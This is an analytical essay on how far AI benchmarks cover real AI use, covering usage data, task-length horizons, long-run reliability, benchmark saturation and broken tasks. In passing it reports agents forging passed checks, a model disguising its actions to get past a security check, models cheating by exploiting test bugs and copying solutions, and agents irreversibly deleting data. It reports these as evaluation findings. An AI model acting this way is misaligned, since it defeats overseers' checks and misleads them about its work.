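A list of human occupations may be the wrong one to measure AI use against. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Caroline Chin and Alex Martin Richmond, who sorted more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. General office work, such as writing emails, summarising text and arranging meetings, made up 61.5% of the messages. Of the remaining messages, which were specific to an occupation, 43.5% belonged to one other than the user's own.

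The second finding barely affects Wang and colleagues' count of the kinds of work that benchmarks cover, because a designer's question about financial data is still a financial task, and a test of financial tasks still covers it. But the finding undermines using employment figures to decide how much testing each occupation deserves, since the number of designers is a poor guide to the number of design requests.

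Much use of AI is not for work. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that work accounted for 32.2% of messages on ChatGPT's personal plans in September 2026. People also ask for recipes, facts and shopping advice. O*NET was not designed to classify these requests, and Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for work-related benchmarks.

The concentration of benchmarks in computing looks less extreme when compared with AI use than with employment, at least for some products. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help made up only 4.6% of consumer requests on ChatGPT. The same set of benchmarks could therefore represent one company's users tolerably well and another's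 very badly.

Management is still underrepresented in benchmarks relative to both employment and Claude use. Anthropic puts it at 7% of US employment and 4% of Claude sessions, but it accounts for only 1.4% of benchmark examples. Managers made up 23% of respondents to the company's survey, so they evidently use Claude mostly for things other than managing. Management's share of tests would have to grow to about three times its current size to match use, and about five times to match employment.

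### Whether use is spreading

Wang and colleagues measured benchmark coverage once, but AI companies have published several rounds of data on AI use. Anthropic sorts samples of conversations by O*NET task and reports the share that involve the ten most common tasks. A falling share means use is spreading beyond those tasks.

The top ten tasks' share of Claude.ai use fell from 24% in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report. An earlier Anthropic report had recorded a rise from 23% to 24%. The Decoder (2026) shows a share of 21% in January 2025, so the decline over the whole period is about two percentage points. Among businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude, the top ten tasks' share rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.

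Use of Claude.ai has recently spread across a wider range of tasks, for several reasons that have little to do with new abilities. Programmers moved some of their work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company counts with developers' traffic. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Claude Code also splits a job into small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so part of the apparent variety in developers' traffic comes from the software's design.

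Almost every task in the February sample had also appeared in an earlier one. In about 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and that share had not changed. People were spreading their requests more evenly across mostly the same kinds of work. However, a fixed list of human tasks omits work that no human job includes, such as supervising hundreds of other AI agents.

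The evidence that use is spreading across more activities is steadier for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 O*NET activities. Search Engine Journal reports that, in the 74 countries with data for every quarter, the ten most common activities fell from an average of 56.0% of work messages in the first quarter of 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Writing fell from 34.1% of all messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, and practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, became the largest category. These data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they are of little use for measuring the agentic work that Wang and colleagues' benchmarks test.

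A spread of this size lowers use coverage even if nobody invents a new kind of task. Suppose an evaluator in early 2025 had tested only the ten most common work activities in an average country. Those tests would have covered 56.0% of work messages then, and at most 51.1% by the third quarter of 2026. Kind coverage would have stayed at 10 of 165 activities.

These data, however, support wider adoption as the cause of the widening gap at least as much as they support growing capability. Anthropic suggests that early users favour specific, valuable uses such as coding, and that later users bring a much wider range of tasks. This fits an earlier Anthropic report, which found that coding made up over half of Claude use in India, where adoption was low, and about a third worldwide, while countries with high adoption had more varied use. The two explanations are hard to separate, because better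 models may be why more people sign up.

A list of tasks also misses changes in how people delegate them. The June report from Anthropic describes a shift from conversations towards long-running work by agents. The median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Both count as the same kind of task, but the agent makes many more decisions on its own, and a test of the chat would not cover those decisions.

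### What a second measurement would need

Researchers who repeated Wang and colleagues' count would have to keep its classification and its rule for including benchmarks. If they changed the labelling model, they would also need to relabel the old tasks, since a model that assigns more labels to each task would raise measured coverage even if the benchmarks stayed the same. At each date, they should include only benchmarks that evaluators still use, because a list of every benchmark ever published can only grow, even if nobody runs the older ones.

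A stricter rule than one task per family would make the result more informative. Researchers could also report the share of families with at least 30 or 100 tasks, and weight each family by how often people ask AI for that kind of work. They could repeat this for each behaviour the tests score.

Data on AI use have to cover the whole year. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Two one-week samples from different seasons could therefore differ in breadth of use only because of the season. Anthropic now samples continuously, which removes this problem, but it changed its methods in other ways at the same time. Comparing the new figures with the old ones would require a period that the company has classified by both methods.

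Wang and colleagues have put their labelled tasks into a public database, *AI Agents for Human Work*, and researchers could use the benchmarks' publication dates to estimate coverage in earlier years. Researchers should also be able to estimate how much of ChatGPT's work use falls within activities that benchmarks test, because OpenAI's 165 activities and Wang and colleagues' 41 both come from O*NET. Measuring coverage by use could give a very different result from measuring it by employment. Getting information, one of the two skills that Wang and colleagues consider overtested, represents 3.1% of employment by their weighting, but an activity of the same name made up 9.9% of American work messages in the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

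## Whether longer tasks outrun what tests can sample

A list of task kinds does not change when an agent takes over decisions that its user once made in a chat, so the length of delegated work has to be examined separately. Length also supports an argument of its own that the coverage gap widens. The argument has four premises:

1. As AI systems improve, they can complete longer tasks, and people give them longer tasks.
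2. The possible courses of action multiply with each step of a task.
3. A long test takes more time and expertise than a short one.
4. Short tests do not predict how a system behaves on long tasks.

The argument depends most on whether short tests predict how AI behaves on long tasks. If they do, evaluators can run thousands of short tests no matter how long real jobs become.

### The length of task that systems can complete

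Most estimates of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. Skilled professionals first attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. One very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

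The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long agents take to do them. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained and easy for a program to score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

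In January 2026, METR published horizon estimates of 3.5 minutes for a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon's growth rate depends on the starting date and the tasks. The table compares METR's older suite of 170 tasks with the 228 tasks of its January suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Trend since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year at the 228-task rate |
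|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the trend since 2019, METR kept the older suite's values for the earliest models. Changing the suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation, so the choice of tasks accounts for part of the apparent acceleration. In March, METR also corrected an error that had affected its measurements. Even at the slowest of these rates, the horizon more than triples every year.

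Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

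The length of tasks AI can complete may be growing more slowly in real work than on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary by Naam from the same month, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in practice. On OpenAI's internal work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam blames the need for mechanical scoring, which favours well-defined tasks over messy ones. He disputes the speed of growth, and the OpenAI figure he cites still rose.

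### The length of work that people delegate

People may not give a system the longest tasks it can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the length of turns in its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

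The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because new users doubled the user base by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more limited office work. The earlier rise had been smooth, whereas Anthropic would expect a jump at each model release if ability alone set the length of turns. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

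This finding weakens the link between capability and the length of work. Anthropic contrasts its 99.9th percentile turn length of about 42 minutes with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The turn length is elapsed time in real use, with interruptions, while METR's horizon is the time a person would need. If an agent worked five times as fast as a person, a five-hour task would take it an hour, still longer than about 999 in 1,000 turns. But a user can steer one job through many turns, so the length of a turn understates the length of a job.

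The overhang gives evaluators some time to test a system on longer jobs before most people assign them, if they have such tests. Long runs are rare, but they still matter for safety because a widely used product has many of them and people supervise them less closely. On Anthropic's service for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest goals and 67% on complex ones. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them were probably still watching.

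Anthropic's figures on turn length cover only interactive use of one coding product, and all its data end in early 2026. By July, OpenAI was describing models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI gave no distribution of run lengths, so its account shows that such work exists but not how common it is.

### How many courses a long task can take

If an agent has three options at each step, a 10-step task has 3^10, or 59,049, possible paths, and a 20-step task has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. An evaluator with 1,000 runs could see at most 1.7% of the paths through the shorter task and 0.00003% of those through the longer one.

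These percentages overstate the difficulty because agents do not choose at random. Suppose an agent takes its usual option 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. In a 20-step task, only 801 paths depart from the usual choices at most twice, but they account for 68% of runs. Tests can therefore cover most runs while covering a tiny share of the possible paths. This becomes less true as tasks get longer. Over 200 steps, the same agent departs from its usual choice about 20 times per run, and two runs will almost never follow the same path.

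A more basic reply is that two paths need separate tests only if they lead to different behaviour. An agent can read five files in 120 orders, and every order may lead to the same repair. Suppose an agent's next action depends on three facts about the run so far: whether the disk is full, whether an earlier check failed and whether the agent may delete files. Tests then need to cover eight situations, even if the run grows from 20 steps to 2,000.

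Agents can take many paths through a task, but their mistakes fall into far fewer groups. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,967 mistakes in software and computer tasks into 78 types within 10 families. Two families, faulty actions and faulty planning, made up about 69% of the mistakes. The number of families is more informative than the number of types, because the researchers drew up the types before sorting and two AI judges often disagreed about which type applied.

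While reading the runs, the researchers also found that some agents had unexpectedly faked success, for instance by forging a passed check. Evaluators must know which differences matter before they can group paths by behaviour, and they often learn this from failures that their groups left out.

Some failures also arise from the order and combination of steps. OpenAI describes an incident in which a security check blocked its long-running model, and the model then got past the check by disguising what it was doing. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. An evaluator who tested the steps separately would miss such a failure.

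The number of paths is therefore a poor measure of how much testing a long task needs. A better measure would be the number of histories that lead to different behaviour. Nobody has counted these for a deployed agent, so we do not know how quickly their number grows with task length.

### What a long test demands

METR's 228-task suite has few of the long tasks that matter most to this question. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Measuring them all would be slow, because three successful attempts at each of 31 eight-hour tasks would take experts at least 744 hours. The same number of attempts at 40-hour tasks would take at least 3,720 hours.

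The suite was also running out of difficult tasks soon after METR expanded it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes it as "nearly saturated" and calls for even longer tasks. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

At this limit, METR's (2026) June estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, which means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left several informative long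 tasks with no data. METR considers none of the three values robust.

Running the same few tasks more often would not help much. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of the variation is therefore between tasks, so evaluators need new long tasks to capture it.

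Long runs also take calendar time that extra computers cannot reduce, because an agent must finish each step before starting the next. METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks. The runs themselves should take only about a day, but the test software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people must review suspicious runs.

Transcripts of long runs are also harder to check. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in agents' runs. The best model found it in fewer than a third of the runs, and the models' accuracy fell as runs grew longer. A small model the researchers trained for this task did better, so the difficulty may be partly a lack of suitable training.

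MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best counterexample to the claim that long tests must take up experts' time. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and study sample inputs. A scoring program then compares the two versions' outputs on hundreds or thousands of test cases. Epoch AI hides 34% of the cases on average, so an agent cannot pass by storing the expected answers.

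In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI describes as near-perfect but not strictly a solution. Another run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600, much less than months of an engineer's pay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the benchmark's best score at 56% in July, which left room for better systems.

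The method works because the original program gives the right answer for every input. Few long jobs come with a way to get the right answers, and the benchmark's 25 programs are all of one general kind. Most are also public, so models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation for several of the programs that agents rebuilt, but it cannot rule out that memory helped.

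MirrorCode also scores only the finished program, not the agent's conduct while producing it, though conduct is often what matters for safety. Rahman and colleagues found runs that scored as successes although the agent had deleted data or damaged its own environment. One agent cleared a large directory to free disk space and destroyed the only copy of a long experiment. Long capability tests are practical because the final product is easy to score, but evaluators still need a way to inspect the steps in between.

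Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the counts for the January suite no longer describe everything METR uses. METR researchers scored the results of at least one open-ended task themselves. The amount of expert work a test needs therefore depends on whether a program can check the result as well as on the task's length. Evaluators can avoid most of that work on long tasks with a clear answer key, but not on long tasks that call for judgement.

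### Whether short tests predict long runs

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful act at each step. The chance of at least one such act in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 2% for 20 steps and 86% for 2,000. An agent that looks safe in a short test can therefore be very likely to do harm in a long job, even if its behaviour stays the same.

If all steps are alike and independent, short tests can still reveal the danger. At a harm rate of 0.1% per step, a hundred 20-step tests have the same 86% chance of including a harmful act as one 2,000-step run, because both contain 2,000 steps. A clean result is also equally informative in both cases. By the rule of three, it rules out only harm rates above about 0.15% per step, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 95% of 2,000-step jobs would include a harmful act. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of such jobs do, an evaluator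 needs about 600,000 clean steps, from either 300 long runs or 30,000 short ones. Longer jobs require testing more steps in total, but each test can stay short.

Short tests miss harm that depends on what has built up during a longer run. An agent might delete files only when its disk is full, and the disk might take 500 steps to fill. A million 20-step tests that start with an empty disk would then never trigger the deletions.

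In current agents, errors at different steps are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assumes independence only as a baseline, under which an agent with 99% reliability per step would be more likely than not to make an error within 69 steps. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

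Short tests could still capture most streaks of wrong steps. At the rates found in software tasks, a streak would last 1.7 steps on average, so most would fit inside a 20-step test, and 100 such tests would contain dozens of them. A stronger reason to doubt short tests is that the consequences of an error last longer than the streak. Rahman and colleagues report that agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs after a first mistake. They also report that the share of mistakes that were new, rather than inherited from earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

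*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) roughly estimates, from records of failed runs, how often earlier errors contribute to later ones. It attributes about 20%, 48% and 33% of failures on three agent benchmarks to something like this process, but cautions that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on such tasks.

Dependence between steps can also make long runs go better than short tests would suggest. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on small tasks that exchange data with other software, both one at a time and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%.

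Wan and colleagues acknowledge that part of that difference comes from the scoring. A chain's score depends on the final part and on earlier parts that later ones need, so the agent can skip or fail some of the others. Successful runs of the 20-part chains made a median of only 14 calls to other software. The result is good evidence against multiplying the failure rates of separate tasks, but weak evidence about jobs of hundreds or thousands of steps.

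*Changes late in a run.* A more direct test is whether an agent that has made no earlier errors fails more often as the number of steps grows. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed fairly small models through runs of up to 400 steps. On one part of the task, counting only steps with no earlier errors, the failure rate rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 afterwards. On a second machine, it rose from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414.

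If the first pair of rates held throughout, an evaluator who extrapolated from the early steps would predict failure in 36% of 400-step runs, but the true figure would be 94%. The counts are very small, and the researchers, who chose this analysis after seeing the data, call it complementary evidence rather than a test.

Much longer runs sometimes break down suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly related to how full the model's working memory was. A tester who watched only the first part of several good runs could easily miss the risk of collapse.

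*Evidence on harmful acts.* Several known causes of unsafe behaviour take time to develop. Agents often compress the record of a long run, and *The Horizon Gap* notes that this can drop a safety instruction that has not yet been relevant. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the long-running model aligned for longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested do extremely well on fixed single-question benchmarks, yet many drift from their goals under pressure from material that builds up in their context.

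More persistent models can also do things that short tests miss. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model worked for an hour before it found a way around a restriction that had made earlier models give up. A 30-minute test of the same model in the same setting would have recorded no breach, and even 100 such tests might have recorded none.

Rahman and colleagues also looked for unsafe acts in their 2,518 runs and found 65, of which 75% were irreversible. The two AI judges disagreed most about this part of the analysis. Many of the unsafe acts came late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed resources to continue. Average run length in the three fields ranged from 10 to 33 steps, with a maximum of 200. The researchers do not report a rate of unsafe acts per step for early and late steps, so the late cases may partly reflect the greater number of steps in long runs.

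For ordinary task success, short tests help predict how well a system will do on longer tasks, though simple multiplication can overestimate or underestimate it. For harmful acts, the evidence suggests that risk builds up over longer tasks, but it consists mainly of incidents, small experiments and plausible mechanisms. Evaluators could strengthen this evidence by recording the number of steps before the first violation, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends, and by comparing the rate of violations per step at different points in runs of several thousand steps.

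Evaluators can sometimes test the effects of build-up without repeating whole jobs. They can save an agent's files and transcript late in a long run and start many short tests from that point. In the example of the full disk, one 500-step run followed by 100 tests of 20 steps takes 2,500 steps, compared with 52,000 for 100 complete runs. However, all 100 tests would share one history, and evaluators would have to know that this history was worth saving. If dangerous histories differ widely, each one needs its own long run, and most of the reduction in steps disappears.

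## What benchmark saturation shows about coverage

METR's task suite is one of many benchmarks that have run short of difficult tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Its coverage depends on which tasks it contains, and those stay the same when it saturates, so saturation alone doesn't show that tests now cover less of what AI does.

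### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. It calls a benchmark stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, because a new type of model might still score higher. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, since models can match people on a test and still differ measurably from one another.

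Their index compares the range of the top five scores with the random error in those scores. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of test items, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

R is the range divided by this error, (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when all five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the range grows relative to the error. The researchers call saturation high from an index of 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

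By default, they replace n, the number of items, with its square root. Their benchmarks have between a few dozen and several hundred thousand items, and the largest would show almost no saturation with the full n. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93% on 400 items. The square root of 400 is 20, which gives a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, an R of 0.27 and an index of 0.93. With all 400 items, the standard error is 1.7 points, R is 1.19 and the index is 0.24. The same scores therefore show very high saturation under the default and low saturation with the full n. Under the default, a benchmark would need about 1.2 million items for this 2-point difference to be statistically significant, compared with about 1,100 under the usual formula.

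Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also measures only how closely the top models' scores cluster, not how near they are to the maximum. Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92, and the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on it. LiveBench, whose designers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers describe LiveBench as stagnated.

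### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks from the reports that large developers published between 2022 and late 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and usable results, mostly ones that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to fill gaps. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Fewer than 29 are probably near their ceilings, because the count includes stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench and the default formula raises every benchmark's saturation index.

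Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant, but age and number of items were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the index is calculated so that the same range of scores gives a lower value when there are more items.

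Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that had distinguished stronger models from weaker ones for years. It has since lost most of its ability to do so. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version. Expert writing appears to delay saturation but not prevent it.

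Many benchmark designers keep their test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. That conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample that small could easily miss a large benefit from privacy. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks in general would run from about 7% to 93%.

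### How long recent benchmarks lasted

Some benchmarks that experts designed to be extremely hard have lasted little more than a year.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.5% | 62.7% | 6 months |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |

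FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives both the July 2025 and September 2026 scores. Between those dates, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The main scores use only private problems, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The current version has 41 of these, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means 40 correct answers.

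The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Earlier models may have lost points for correct answers, so some of the rise may come from these changes. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the original problems with their solutions. This access did not visibly help GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld.

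ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes this score to agent software with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models. By that measure the benchmark is not saturated, but the score is far above the best in March, which was 0.5%.

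Tests of hacking ability have also become too easy. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The firm used extra training and human expertise, and it sells AI-based security testing, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, gave Axios another reason for caution, arguing that if every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the benchmark.

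Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The examples above support that for some prominent benchmarks. But they are a poor guide to how long benchmarks last on average, because a benchmark that saturates quickly attracts more attention than one that lasts. Among the benchmarks over five years old that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 45.5% did not have high saturation.

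### Broken tasks

A benchmark can also stop being informative because its faults hold scores down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a case. Engineers had already checked its 500 software repair tasks for faults. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

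The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the scoring program required details that the instructions did not mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, it checked for features that the instructions did not include.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could not solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The benchmark would then be close to saturation, even though models still appear to fail a fifth of its tasks.

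Models can exceed such a ceiling if they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers counted 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

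The record score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro corresponds to 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the record model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some broken tasks have checks so weak that an incomplete repair passes. The model may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

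Benchmarks outside programming often have faults too. Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems across FrontierMath's four tiers. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers and leaked data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

Nominal coverage therefore overstates real coverage, because a broken task counts towards the kinds of work a benchmark covers even if its result gives no information about the system. Kinds of work with few tasks are the most likely to be left without a sound test. If 30% of tasks are broken at random, a kind with one task has a 30% chance of having no sound test, while a kind with five has a chance of about 0.2%. Programming has enough tasks that some sound ones would remain, but the neglected occupations in Wang and colleagues' count may not.

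Weak checks also make a clean record less informative. If a check catches only a fraction d of failures, n clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3/(n × d). After 1,000 clean runs, that bound is 0.6% for a check that catches half of all failures, compared with 0.3% for one that catches them all.

More capable AI can help repair benchmarks. OpenAI found that AI agents could inspect tasks, scoring programs and failed attempts in a depth that used to be too expensive. For tasks that both engineers and agents reviewed, the faults they named overlapped in 74% of cases. The agents seemed weaker at spotting lenient checks, which are the more worrying kind of fault for safety because they make failures look like successes. Engineers recorded lenient checks in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents recorded them in 4.1%.

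### What a saturated score can still show

Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. A low score on a hard test supports this argument. Suppose an evaluator is worried about cyberattacks that would take an expert a month, and has a test whose longest tasks take a day. A model that fails most of the one-day tasks is very unlikely to manage a month-long attack. Once a model passes them all, the test is saturated and the evaluator can no longer use it to rule out that ability, although the model may still lack it.

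Slater made a similar point about existing cyber tests, telling Axios that they measure only the "bare bones fundamentals" and are far from showing what a model could do in a real environment. A developer with only such tests has to build a harder one, or assume that the model has the ability and rely on safeguards.

The right score also depends on the question. An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same software, so Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is the relevant figure. But to rule out an ability, the evaluator needs the highest score anyone can get from the model, since a malicious user could build better software too, so the 99.9% matters more. Broken tasks are especially misleading in this second case, because a scoring program that rejects correct work can make a model look too weak to be dangerous.

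An alignment test can still be useful after it is saturated. Suppose five models each respect their users' permissions in all 1,000 scenarios of a test. The test no longer distinguishes between them, but each perfect score still rules out a failure rate above about 0.3% in situations like the test's, provided the scoring is sound and the models would behave the same way outside the test. A perfect score is also the goal in alignment. Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard saturation as good news when the benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task.

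The test cannot show which of the five is safest. To find out, evaluators need more runs or harder scenarios. They also need to know why the scores are perfect. If a developer trained its model on the test's scenarios until it passed, the result provides little evidence of how the model would behave in similar scenarios that the training left out.

### Whether replacements are broader or only harder

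When a benchmark saturates, its successor could include more kinds of task, harder tasks of the same kind, or both. Recent successors differ widely in which of these they include.

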